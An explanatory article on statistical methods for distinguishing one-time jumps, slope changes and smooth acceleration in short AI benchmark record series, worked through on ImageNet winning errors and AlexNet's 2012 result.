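# Telling jumps from slope changes in short AI performance records, with the 2012 deep learning transition as the test case

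## Record series in AI and the dispute over 2012

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule, used to test AI systems. Since every system faces the same tasks, researchers can compare programs from different years. A record series, also called a performance frontier, lists the best result so far by date. People who study the pace of AI search these series for signs that progress sped up at some point. A favourite case is 2012, when a deep neural network, a kind of program then out of favour, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Within two years nearly every entrant used one. Researchers agree that the methods changed but disagree about the pace of progress, and the best-known record bearing on that question contains eight numbers.

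Most statistical tools for detecting a change of trend suit series measured on a regular schedule, such as monthly unemployment or daily temperature. A record series gains an entry only when somebody beats the old best, so it has few points and their dates are uneven. A record also cannot get worse, so its values do not fluctuate around a trend as temperatures do. Because a record is an extreme value, it tends to improve when more teams compete, even if the typical attempt does not. The series ends once systems get nearly everything right, because there is little left to measure and researchers move to a harder benchmark.

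### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran an annual competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, on 1,000 of those categories. Each team trained its program on the same 1.2 million or so labelled photographs and then ran it on test photographs whose labels the organisers withheld. Under the scoring rule in ImageNet (2011), a program may name up to five categories for each photograph, because a photograph can show several objects but has only one label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the named categories matches the label.

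AlexNet won in 2012 with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and was ahead on nearly all categories, according to ImageNet's later analysis. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it under the team name SuperVision. The leading rival programs took hand-designed measurements of small image patches, pooled them into one long list of numbers per photograph, and fed the lists to a simple trained classifier. AlexNet instead learned its own measurements from the raw pixels. It was a deep convolutional neural network, a stack of layers of simple arithmetic units in which the early layers apply the same small filters all over the image. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers and trained for about a week on two graphics processors, according to the team's description, which ImageNet (2012) posted with the results.

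*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account, gives the winning errors for 2010 to 2014. ImageNet's official results agree with these figures and supply the later years. They list winning errors of 28.191% for 2010, 6.656% for 2014, 3.567% for 2015 and 2.991% for 2016.

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error (%) | Fall since previous year (points) |
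|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | hand-designed measurements | 28.2 | – |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | hand-designed measurements | 25.8 | 2.4 |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | deep network | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | deep networks | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | deep networks | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 2015 | Microsoft Research (ResNet) | deep networks | 3.6 | 3.1 |
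| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | deep networks | 3.0 | 0.6 |

All seven figures are for entries that used only the training photographs the organisers supplied. AlexNet reached 15.3% with extra training data, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses that figure. Putting 15.3% into the table without changing the other figures would make the 2012 fall about one percentage point larger and the 2013 fall about one point smaller.

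The test also changed slightly. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, and have kept the dataset fixed since. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable, because the number of categories and the amount of training data stayed about the same. AlexNet's developers also ran a version of the network on the 2010 test photographs, which allows a more direct comparison. Its error was 17.0%, against 28.2% for that year's winner, so an easier test in 2012 cannot explain the gap.

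The competition ran once more, in 2017, and *ILSVRC2017 overview* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the winning error as 2.25%. For comparison, the better of the two trained people whom Russakovsky and colleagues tested had an error rate of about 5.1%. The organisers retired the classification task after the 2017 round, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes its job as a benchmark as "essentially done". The worked series stops at 2016, but stopping it a year later would be just as defensible.

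The table lists annual winners, which need not set records, although each of these did. Without AlexNet, the best 2012 entry would have had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 25.8% of the year before. A record series would then have no entry for 2012, and a reader could not tell from it whether the field had made no progress or no contest had been held.

### Four readings of the same numbers

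There are four main ways to read a series like this one.

- **Jump:** AlexNet lowered the error once, by several points, and the error afterwards went on falling at its old rate.
- **Bend:** from 2012 on the error fell at a lastingly faster rate, with no gap in the trend at the moment of change.
- **Smooth acceleration:** the rate of progress had been rising gradually all along, and no particular date marks a change.
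- **Continuity:** the underlying rate never changed, and 2012 was simply a good year.

The table gives some support to both a jump and a slope change. Error fell by 9.4 points in 2012, nearly twice the next largest fall, which fits a jump. But the falls in 2013 and 2014 were also about twice the only recorded fall before AlexNet, which favours a slope change. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point" in one place and describe a "steady reduction of error every year" in another. The first statement is about methods and the second about results, so they do not contradict each other, but a reader could quote their paper in support of either a break or continuity.

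The case for a break rests largely on how the field behaved. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper on how such changes of method come about, reports that nobody submitted a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011. It quotes Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on such networks, as saying that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 competition. Meanwhile, the older methods improved slowly. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), a team from Singapore got an error of 22.4% with a "traditional framework" that it entered alongside its neural networks. Without neural networks, then, the best error would have fallen by about two points a year between 2010 and 2013. This is decent evidence that deep networks put the field well ahead of where it would otherwise have been in 2013.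 It is weaker evidence about later years, because most of the people who might have improved the older methods had by then stopped working on them.

A switch of method can produce any of the first three shapes, however, and telling them apart requires knowing the trend before the switch, which is where the record is thinnest. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* points out that the competition had run for only two years before 2012, which leaves the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". If the trend was a straight line, the error should have dropped another 2.4 points in 2012, to 23.4%. AlexNet's error was 7.0 points below that, which equals about three years of progress at the earlier rate. On two other scales of measurement, AI Impacts gets four years and six. All three estimates fall short of the ten years that the group was looking for in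 this case, but they all rely on a rate of progress calculated from only two data points.

The 2020 AI Impacts study goes further back and finds what looks like a strong acceleration. Programs took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then three years to overtake a trained one. The study counts from a 1998 network built for image classification and uses the median of five volunteers as the untrained level. Most of those 14 years predate ImageNet, and the study has no scores for them. A long wait before the first measurement is about equally consistent with a change in slope, a jump or a smooth curve.

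Leaving out even one year can change how a record looks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* prints a shortened table with only 2010, 2012 and 2014. The error falls by 11.8 points over the first two years and by 9.7 over the next two, so the decline looks fairly even and AlexNet's jump almost disappears. The number of entries also rose, from 29 in 2012 to 81 in 2013 by Park and colleagues' count, so some of the later progress may reflect more attempts.

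### Why the shape matters

Suppose the error on some benchmark halves every four years. A jump that halves it once more leaves it at half the trend value in that year and every year after. If the slope changes instead, so that the error halves every two years, then after four years both cases have a quarter of the starting error, compared with half under the old trend. After sixteen years, the old trend gives a sixteenth of the starting error, the jump gives a thirty-second, and the slope change gives 1/256. Every later forecast depends on which change took place, because the gain from a slope change compounds while the gain from a jump stays fixed.

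The more serious mistake is to treat a jump as a slope change. Between 2011 and 2013, the winning ImageNet error rate fell by 14.1 percentage points, or about seven a year. A forecaster who expected that pace to continue would have predicted an error rate below zero by 2015.

### Lines, residuals, p-values and power

A *fitted line* is the straight line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points. For the seven ImageNet winners, it falls by 4.6 percentage points a year. A *residual* is the vertical distance from the line to a point. For 2012 the line gives 18.3% and AlexNet got 16.4%, so the residual is −1.9 percentage points.

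That is surprisingly small. The points for 2011 and 2016 both lie farther from the line, at +2.9 and +3.3. AlexNet and its successors are among the data and have pulled the line down towards themselves, so a break need not show up as one large residual. It can show up as a pattern: here the first two residuals are positive, the next four negative and the last one positive, which suggests that a single straight line has the wrong shape. (In 2016 the line even gives an error slightly below zero.)

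Luck with the test photographs does not explain residuals of this size. Russakovsky and colleagues drew thousands of random samples from the test set, with repeats allowed, and scored AlexNet on each, which gave a 99.9% confidence interval of 16.0% to 16.8%. AlexNet was therefore certainly better than its rivals, but this does not settle whether the *trend* changed. The scatter around the trend that matters for that question comes from which ideas happened to work in which year, and there are only seven observations of it, however many photographs each one is based on.

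A *null hypothesis* is the default explanation that an analyst tries to rule out. Here, it is that nothing special happened in 2012: the six yearly falls in the table all came from the same process, and chance alone decided their order. (This is crude, since falls must shrink as the error nears zero.) The largest fall was then equally likely to land in any of the six years, so the probability that it landed in 2012 is one in six, or about 0.17. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as striking as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, analysts reject a null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so they would not reject this one. That threshold gives a false alarm in at most one in twenty cases where the null hypothesis is true.

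Even the figure of 0.17 holds only if the analyst had a reason to single out 2012 before seeing the results. Some year always has the largest fall, so the calculation means nothing if the analyst picked 2012 because its fall was the largest.

The failure to reject also does not show that nothing happened. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size, and this test has none at the 0.05 level. With six falls, its p-value cannot drop below one in six, so it would still have been 0.17 if AlexNet had cut the error to 1%. The test would need at least twenty yearly falls, and so 21 competitions, before its p-value could reach 0.05, and ImageNet held eight. Tests that use the sizes of the falls as well as their order can do better, but they must assume how much progress normally varies from year to year, and seven points are hardly enough to check that assumption.

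## Jumps, bends and smooth acceleration written as equations

Any test that uses the sizes of the yearly falls needs a formula for the trend. One equation covers the straight line, the jump and the bend:

y(t) = a + b·t + d·1[t ≥ τ] + g·max(0, t − τ) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the record in year t, and τ (tau) is the break date. The first two terms make a straight line with height a at t = 0 and slope b per year. The expression 1[t ≥ τ] equals 0 before the break date and 1 from then on, so the whole later part of the line shifts by d. The expression max(0, t − τ) is 0 up to and including year τ and then rises by 1 each year, so the slope after the break is b + g. The last term, e(t), is the error, which covers whatever the trend leaves out, such as luck in which ideas worked that year. Analysts usually assume that these errors average zero, have the same variance σ² every year, and are independent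 of one another.

If d and g are both zero, the trend is a single straight line. If only d differs from zero, there are two parallel lines with a gap between them, which is a jump. If only g does, there are two lines of different slope that meet at τ, which is a bend. With both terms the lines have different slopes and need not meet at all. (Since progress on an error rate is downward, a helpful jump or bend has a negative d or g.)

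Least squares, the fitting rule behind the straight line through the seven ImageNet winners, works for the other shapes too. With τ set to 2012, it gives:

| Model | Slope before (points a year) | Jump in 2012 (points) | Slope after (points a year) | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −4.6 | – | −4.6 | 32.6 |
| Jump only | −3.4 | −6.7 | −3.4 | 8.7 |
| Bend only | −6.8 | – | −3.8 | 19.9 |
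| Jump and bend | −2.4 | −8.1 | −3.5 | 8.1 |

Most of the improvement over the straight line comes from allowing a jump. Adding a bend to the jump barely helps, and an extra term can never make the fit worse, so the last row's small lead is not evidence of a bend. Oddly, the bend-only fit shows progress *slowing* in 2012, partly because an error percentage has little room to fall once it is near zero, and partly because the fit forces the two lines to meet.

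### Perron's three models

The standard versions of these shapes come from economics. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, treated the crash of 1929 as a change in the level of the American economy's trend and the period after 1973 as a change in its slope. Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007), in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*, call these models "crash" and "changing growth", and add a "mixed" model in which level and slope change together. In the notation above, the crash model includes d, the changing growth model includes g, and the mixed model includes both.

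Perron asked whether economic shocks fade or last. A series has a *unit root* if each year's shock changes its level permanently. *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (Byrne and Perman, 2006) reports that earlier work had found unit roots in 13 of 14 American economic series. When Perron allowed for one break, 10 of 13 series looked like temporary fluctuations around a broken trend.

The same question matters for AI records. Researchers build on the previous best system, so a lucky discovery probably does stay in the record. But if every year's surprise is permanent, a jump is just a large surprise. Carrion-i-Silvestre and colleagues make this point about tests whose null hypothesis has a unit root and no break. Under that hypothesis, a level shift has to count as an extreme draw from the ordinary distribution of shocks. Whether AlexNet was a break or an unusually good year then depends on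 how large the ordinary surprises are, which can't be determined from the equation alone.

Byrne and Perman turn the switch on at the break date, as the equation above does, while Carrion-i-Silvestre and colleagues turn it on one period later. A jump that first appears in the 2012 figure therefore has a break date of 2012 in the first convention and 2011 in the second. This one-period difference hardly matters in decades of quarterly figures, but it does in a record with seven entries.

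### Joined and unjoined lines

Joining the lines means setting d to zero. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) does this with a single extra term, which changes the slope and adjusts the intercept to keep the trend continuous. An analyst who leaves the lines unjoined has to estimate d, even if only the slope matters. Either choice can mislead, and Perron and Zhu (2005), in *Structural breaks with deterministic and stochastic trends*, studied how including or omitting the level-shift term d affects estimates of a slope change and its date.

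Unjoined lines can exaggerate a change of slope. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, examined the claim that global warming slowed after 2001. Two unjoined lines fitted to HadCRUT4, a widely used temperature record, seem to have significantly different slopes, but that comparison does not account for the jump allowed between the lines. A test that accounts for both the jump and the change of slope gives a p-value of 0.06 for HadCRUT4 and 0.30 for the record kept by the American agency NOAA. When Rahmstorf and colleagues joined the lines, the change of slope did not reach 80% confidence in any of five temperature records.

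Fitting two joined lines gives misleading slopes when the data contain a real jump. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023) shows this with ozone measurements from Centennial, Wyoming. Two lines joined in April 2004 understate the rise before that date and show a fall afterwards that comes entirely from an abrupt drop. The note recommends allowing an offset when level and slope both change. The bend-only fit to ImageNet has the same problem. Because the fit can't include a jump, its first line has to fall steeply to get near AlexNet's result. That line's slope is −6.8 points a year, although the error fell by only 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011.

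Knowledge of the subject can sometimes settle whether the lines should join. Rahmstorf and colleagues suspect that a jump in the global temperature trend is unphysical, and Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *Is a Recent Surge in Global Warming Detectable?*, also consider joined lines more realistic. On a benchmark, however, a new program can beat the old one by any margin. Unjoined lines are therefore the safer default for AI records, though they require estimating one more number from very few points.

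Even in a long series, the choice of model can change the number and dates of the breaks. In *Changepoint Detection*, Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021) fitted several of these models to 362 years of temperatures from central England. Joined lines gave one break, in 1973. Parallel lines with a jump also gave one, but in 1988. Unjoined lines with free slopes gave three, in 1700, 1739 and 1988. Shi and colleagues preferred the last model, with a probability of 0.64 against 0.12 for the joined lines.

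They also tried flat steps with no slope and found seven breaks, the last few of which formed a rising staircase. To see how easily this happens, they generated 500 artificial series with a steady trend. A standard score that rewards close fit and penalises extra terms selected the model with a trend in only 18% of them. This is a particular danger for AI records, because a record plotted by date forms a staircase, staying flat until somebody beats it. An analyst who leaves out b will find jumps in steady progress.

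### Gradual changes and borrowed progress

The simplest smooth alternative is the quadratic, y = a + b·t + c·t², which has no break date and whose slope changes by 2c every year. Fitted to the ImageNet winners, it leaves a sum of squared residuals of 13.7, lower than that of the bend in 2012, which has the same number of free values. But the fitted curve shows improvement slowing smoothly, from 7.5 points a year in 2010 to 1.8 in 2016. It also turns upwards near the end of 2017, which a record of lowest errors cannot do.

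A logistic curve avoids that problem. Its equation is y = L + (U − L)/(1 + exp((t − m)/s)), where y is the error at time t, U the starting level, L the final level, m the midpoint and s a measure of how long the transition takes. The error falls slowly at first, fastest at m, and slowly again as it approaches L. Progress on a benchmark can therefore speed up and then slow down without a break, simply because errors have upper and lower limits.

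Byrne and Perman describe a gradual jump, which replaces the switch with 1 − exp(−θ(t − τ + 1)) from the break date τ on. With θ = 0.5, 39% of the jump arrives in the first year, 63% by the second and 78% by the third. As θ grows, the curve approaches the ordinary step. A gradual jump is plausible when other teams take a few years to exploit a new method.

The *bent cable* does the same for a bend. Ferreira and Zocchi (2020) give its equation in *A family of smooth piecewise-linear models with probabilistic interpretations*. The cable replaces the sharp corner of the ramp with the curve (t − τ + ζ)²/(4ζ) between τ − ζ and τ + ζ, where ζ (zeta) is half the width of the transition. In that zone, the slope changes steadily from its old value to its new one. As ζ shrinks to zero, the cable becomes a sharp bend. If the zone covers the whole record, only the curved part is visible, and it is quadratic.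 A sharp bend and a smooth acceleration are therefore two extremes of the same family of curves, and they differ in the value of ζ.

Short records give poor estimates of ζ. Sonderegger warns in *bent.cable*, the manual page for software that fits this model, that the fit often has a long flat ridge instead of a peak. Many combinations of date and width then fit about equally well.

The smoothing curve can also create features that are not in the data. An older method rounds the corner with a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, and Ferreira and Zocchi note that this leaves a bulge where the lines meet. The slope overshoots its new value by about a tenth of the change in slope before settling, which could be mistaken for a brief burst of progress.

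A jump may also be temporary, only bringing progress forward. EViews' *Unit Root Tests with a Breakpoint*, a software guide, defines a variable that equals 1 on the break date and 0 in all other years, so the series returns to its old trend immediately after the jump. A record cannot fall, so it stays flat until the old trend catches up. The length of this flat period in years is the size of the jump divided by the old yearly gain.

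AlexNet's error rate on ImageNet was 7.0 points below a trend that was falling by 2.4 points a year, which put it almost three years ahead. If it had only brought forward progress that was coming anyway, the record would have stayed at 16.4% through 2014 and reached 16.2% in 2015. The winners' actual error rates in those two years were 6.7% and 3.6%. AlexNet therefore did more than bring forward progress, unless the old trend was far steeper than the first two competitions suggest.

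### What each shape does to the yearly gains

Subtracting each year's value from the next turns the general equation into one about yearly changes:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = b + d·1[t = τ] + g·1[t > τ] + e(t) − e(t − 1)

A jump now affects only one year, while a bend changes the average of all later years. The table shows the yearly fall in error, in percentage points, for an imaginary benchmark where error had been falling by 2 points a year.

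| Shape | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Jump of 6 points in year 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bend in year 3, to 4 points a year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Jump and bend in year 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradual jump of 6 points, half of what remains arriving each year | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.38 |
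| Temporary jump of 6 points | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bent cable, curving from the end of year 1 to the end of year 5 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4 |

If the series in the last two rows start from the same error, they never differ by more than 0.2 points, so no realistic amount of data from one benchmark could distinguish them.

The falls in ImageNet error show signs of both a jump and a bend, but the four after 2012 (4.7, 5.0, 3.1 and 0.6 points) also tend to shrink, much as they would after a gradual jump. A gradual jump is somewhat plausible because most teams took up deep networks only after 2012, but the falls would also shrink as error approached zero.

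Yearly gains are noisier than the record itself. Each year's error enters two gains, with opposite signs, so the noise in the gains has twice the variance of the noise in the record. A single poor year therefore produces a small gain followed by a large one, which can look like the start of a jump.

### Shapes that annual data cannot separate

Suppose the ImageNet error had fallen steadily by 9.4 points over the twelve months between the 2011 and 2012 competitions and then resumed its old rate of decline. There would have been two bends with a steep stretch between them and no jump, but the annual results would look exactly as they would after an overnight drop. Beaulieu and colleagues note that a continuous temperature change within a year can likewise appear as a discontinuity in annual figures. A "jump" in an annual record can therefore only mean a change that was complete by the next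 competition. Results from the months in between would be needed to tell whether it was sudden or gradual.

A bend in one year can also produce the same annual results as a jump and a bend together a year later. For example, suppose an error falls by 2.4 points a year until 2011 and by 5.0 a year afterwards, giving 28.2, 25.8, 20.8, 15.8 and 10.8 for 2010 to 2014. These results fit a bend in 2011 with g = −2.6, but they fit equally well a bend in 2012 with the same g plus a jump of −2.6 that year. No statistical test can distinguish the two descriptions, because both give the same five numbers.

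More generally, the two lines meet d/g years before τ. If that gap is a year or less, moving the bend back to the meeting point removes the need for a jump, but if it is much longer, a bend alone is not enough. In the ImageNet fit with both terms, d/g is about 7.5 years, so the lines meet in the middle of 2004, six years before the first competition. On this scale, a slightly earlier bend cannot replace the jump. The argument is weak because the line before 2012 is based on two results.

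### Extrapolating from two points

The straight-line prediction for 2012 uses only two results:

2 × y(2011) − y(2010) = 2 × 25.8 − 28.2 = 23.4

Multiplying a quantity by 2 multiplies its variance by 4. With independent errors of variance σ², the prediction therefore has variance 4σ² + σ² = 5σ². AlexNet's own result adds another σ², so the gap of 7.0 points has variance 6σ² and a standard deviation of about 2.4σ. The 2011 result matters most because the prediction doubles it. If that year's winner had reached 23.8% instead of 25.8%, the prediction would have been 19.4% and the gap 3.0 points.

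With n equally spaced results before the break, the variance of the prediction is σ²(4n + 2)/(n(n − 1)). It would fall from 5σ² with two results to 2.3σ² with three, 1.1σ² with five and about 0.5σ² with ten. A few competitions before 2010 would have helped answer this question far more than the ones after 2014.

Two points also give no estimate of σ, because the line passes through both and leaves no residuals. Shi and colleagues require at least three years in every segment for this reason. A line fitted to the five results from 2012 to 2016 gives a σ of about 1.6 points. With that value, the 7.0-point gap has a standard deviation of about 4.0 points, so the gap is less than two standard deviations. This σ may be too large, because the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, so they partly reflect a curve rather than chance.

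If surprises are permanent, the analyst compares the 9.4-point fall in 2012 with the 2.4-point fall in 2011. The difference between them has twice the variance of a single year's fall. The record before 2012 contains only one annual fall, which is too few to estimate how much these falls normally vary.

Results from after 2012 make the estimated jump much more precise only if the analyst assumes something about the slope. If the slopes before and after the jump can differ, the estimate of 8.1 points has variance 5.6σ², and the two early results contribute 5σ² of that however many competitions follow. If the analyst assumes that the slope stayed the same, the later results also help estimate the earlier line, and the variance falls to 1.9σ², about a third as much. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend such restrictions in general because they give more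 precise estimates and more powerful tests. Here, however, the restriction rules out a bend, and whether there was one is half of what the analyst wanted to find out.

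## Deciding which results count as the record

Six teams sent 16 entries to ImageNet's 2012 classification contest, with top-5 errors from 15.3% to 41.0% on ImageNet's official list. A trend line uses only one number per year. The rule for picking that number, the frontier definition, can shrink a jump, move it to another year or spread it into a smooth acceleration before anyone runs a statistical test.

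### Rules for drawing a frontier

The usual choice is the running best. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), a study of record-setting in competitions and engineering, defines the record after n attempts on a task as the largest of the scores x₁ to xₙ, in order of attempt. For an error rate, the record is the smallest score. A jump by the leader appears in this series immediately and at full size, while a year of worse results appears only as a flat stretch. A slope change can appear late, because if one system is three years ahead of its rivals, their faster progress doesn't show until one of them passes it.

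Researchers often fit curves to the running best, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does for 14 benchmarks. They must then decide whether to list the record only when it changes or to repeat it at every date in between. Repeating it adds points but no information, so a test that treats those points as independent will understate the uncertainty.

Taking the best result of each year avoids part of this problem. Earlier results don't carry over, so the series can get worse and a lucky score affects only that year. A lasting jump looks much the same as in the running best, but a short-lived lead becomes a spike. A change in slope shows up sooner because new results don't have to beat an old outlier first.

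A series of competition winners is narrower still. It covers one test with one deadline a year, so even gradual gains appear as yearly steps. It also ends when the organisers stop holding the competition. The ImageNet competition ended in 2017, but AI Impacts, using data from the results site Papers with Code, found that performance on ImageNet kept improving until 2020.

An average of the top few results is less sensitive to a single team. If the leader improves by J points and the others don't improve, the average of the top k rises by only J/k, and the rest of the jump appears as the others catch up. The average therefore makes a jump look like a gradual rise, and it delays a slope change that starts with the leader. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the top five models to judge whether a benchmark can still distinguish between systems, because fewer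 give unstable estimates and more would include outdated models. ImageNet had only four teams in 2011, too few for a top-five average with one result per team.

Whether we count teams or entries matters too. The three best teams of 2012 average 23.2%, but the three best entries average 19.3%, because two of those entries came from AlexNet's developers.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) recommends using a high percentile of scores, such as the 98th, among models with similar computing power. A single outlier, or a single model that saw the test questions in training, barely changes this percentile. The method works with hundreds of models, but with six teams the 98th percentile is almost the same as the top score.

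Another approach is to count only the best results achieved under fixed rules. This excludes progress that came from changing whatever the rules hold constant. If budgets grow faster from some year on, the unrestricted record may change slope while the record at a fixed budget stays straight. ImageNet's standard rule fixed the training photographs but not the computing power. AlexNet's jump therefore still appears when training data is held fixed, but nobody knows how large it would be if computing power were fixed too.

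The best entries that used extra training data give a different series, with errors of 15.3% in 2012, 11.2% in 2013 and 11.4% in 2014, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. Progress in this series seems to stop in 2014 because the strongest teams that year used only the supplied photographs. The lowest error on that track fell to 6.7%.

Mixing rules within one series is worse than using the wrong rule throughout. AI Impacts uses 15.3% for AlexNet, with extra data. For 2015 it uses 4.5%, a single network's error on the validation photographs, instead of the contest result of 3.6%. AI Impacts wanted to find the years in which programs passed two human scores, and those are the same either way, but the slope changes. The error falls by 3.6 percentage points a year between the two figures AI Impacts uses and by 4.3 between the official ones.

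Even under strict rules, the standard for a record can change. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) examines a speedrun, a contest to train a language model in the least time. After the organisers re-timed record 21, the next record counted as 0.8% faster, though it was 1.9% slower than the old time.

The last option takes cost into account. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) puts a system on the frontier if no other system gets a higher score from a smaller input. The frontier is the running best score when the input is release date, and a trade-off curve when the input is cost, like the one that *The Capability Frontier* (2026) draws for 21 language models on 16 benchmarks.

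To look for a break, an analyst would need a curve of best score against budget for every year. A new method that wins only on a large budget raises the expensive end of the curve and leaves the cheap end unchanged. The yearly scores then jump at a high budget and rise later at a low one, once costs have fallen. A steady fall in costs can also produce a bend in the low-budget scores when the best scores at any price have no bend.

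Some analysts draw a separate frontier for each kind of system. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Their frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

When the ImageNet results are split the same way, error falls by about 5 percentage points a year for deep networks (from 16.4% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014) and about 2 for hand-designed systems (from 28.2% in 2010 to 22.4% in 2013). The 22.4% is the error listed in ImageNet's 2013 results for the Singapore team's "traditional framework", a separate entry from the team's best, which had an error of 13.0%. The jump no longer appears in either series because it is the gap between them. Splitting by method is a fair way to compare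 how fast the methods improve, but a poor way to test for a break in the overall record, since the analyst has already introduced one by choosing the groups.

### The leader moved in 2012 and the field in 2013

Russakovsky and colleagues list the error of nearly every team up to 2014, so one can draw several frontiers through the same contest. The table gives top-5 errors in per cent for entries that used only the supplied photographs.

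| Year | Classification teams | Winner | Runner-up | Average of top three | Median team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 35.5 | 58.3 |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8 | 31.0 | 30.9 | 33.5 |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4 | 26.2 | 23.2 | 27.0 |
| 2013 | 18 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 17.7 |
| 2014 | over 20 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 | about 14 |

Within the same contest, the break date depends on whether the record follows winners or runners-up. The winner's largest fall, 9.4 points, came in 2012, while the runner-up's, 13.2 points, came in 2013. Fitting two parallel lines with a jump between them gives the same dates, with a good fit in both cases. For the winners, the sum of squared residuals is 2.4 with a jump in 2012 and 8.5 with a jump in 2013. For the runners-up, it is 28.1 with a jump in 2012 and 2.4 with a jump in 2013.

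The average of the top three falls by 4.5, 7.7, 10.5 and 5.4 points. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots individual entries, with deep networks in green, and shows that one team changed its method in 2012 and most of the others followed in 2013. An analyst who saw only the first three falls in the average would probably miss this abrupt change and describe a smooth acceleration.

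The median is the least useful column. Its largest fall, almost 25 points, came in 2011, before anyone had entered a deep network. Most of that fall happened because fewer weak teams entered. Seven of the eleven teams in 2010 had errors above 50%, compared with one of the four teams in 2011.

Each year's winning score is the right series for judging whether the best available performance changed course, and in that series the change comes in 2012. The full field's results are still useful for checking whether a winning score was a fluke. Nine of the 18 teams in 2013 beat AlexNet's score, so it was not a fluke.

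### What the best of many attempts does on its own

Even if nobody makes any progress, the best result so far rises as attempts accumulate, quickly at first and then more and more rarely. Suppose every attempt is a random draw from the same normal distribution. The expected best of 10 draws is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, rising to about 2.5 for 100 draws and 3.2 for 1,000. Each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best of them, so the nth sets a record with probability 1/n. Counting the first attempt as a record, the average number of records is 2.9 in 10 attempts, 5.2 in 100 and 7.5 in 1,000.

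The record moves in steps even when progress is steady. After a lucky attempt, it stays flat until the trend catches up or another lucky attempt beats it, so steady progress looks like stagnation followed by a recovery.

These lucky scores also break the usual assumption that errors are independent and average zero. In a running best, the errors tend to be favourable, and a lucky score stays in the series until somebody beats it.

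Growth in the number of attempts can look like a jump or a bend in the record. A lasting one-time rise in attempts per year improves the yearly best once, which is a jump, while continued growth keeps improving it, which can look like a bend. The effect weakens as the number of attempts grows, since going from 10 to 100 improves the yearly best by 0.97 standard deviations and going from 100 to 1,000 improves it by 0.73.

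ImageNet's classification contest had such a surge, growing from six teams in 2012 to 18 in 2013. If teams' scores were random draws from the same normal distribution, this growth would raise the expected best score from 1.27 to 1.82 standard deviations above the mean. The 2013 results allow a more direct estimate. The lowest error among six randomly chosen teams from that year would average 13.0%, compared with 11.7% for all 18. The larger field may therefore explain about 1.3 of the 4.7 percentage points by which the winning error fell from 2012 to 2013.

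That leaves a fall of 3.4 points, still more than the 2.4 points in 2011. The surge therefore weakens the case for a bend but doesn't remove it, though a one-point margin over a single earlier fall is weak evidence. The estimate also assumes that the newcomers were no better or worse than the rest. If the strongest teams would have entered anyway, the surge accounts for less of the fall. Some of the newcomers presumably came because of AlexNet, so it is debatable whether the fit should control for the number of researchers.

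The number of attempts can't explain AlexNet's lead. Its five rivals had an average error of 28.9% with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which puts AlexNet 3.7 standard deviations ahead of their average. The best of six draws from a normal distribution is expected to be 1.3 standard deviations ahead of the mean, and it would take several thousand draws to expect a lead of 3.7. Five teams give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the gap is much too wide to come from picking the best of six results.

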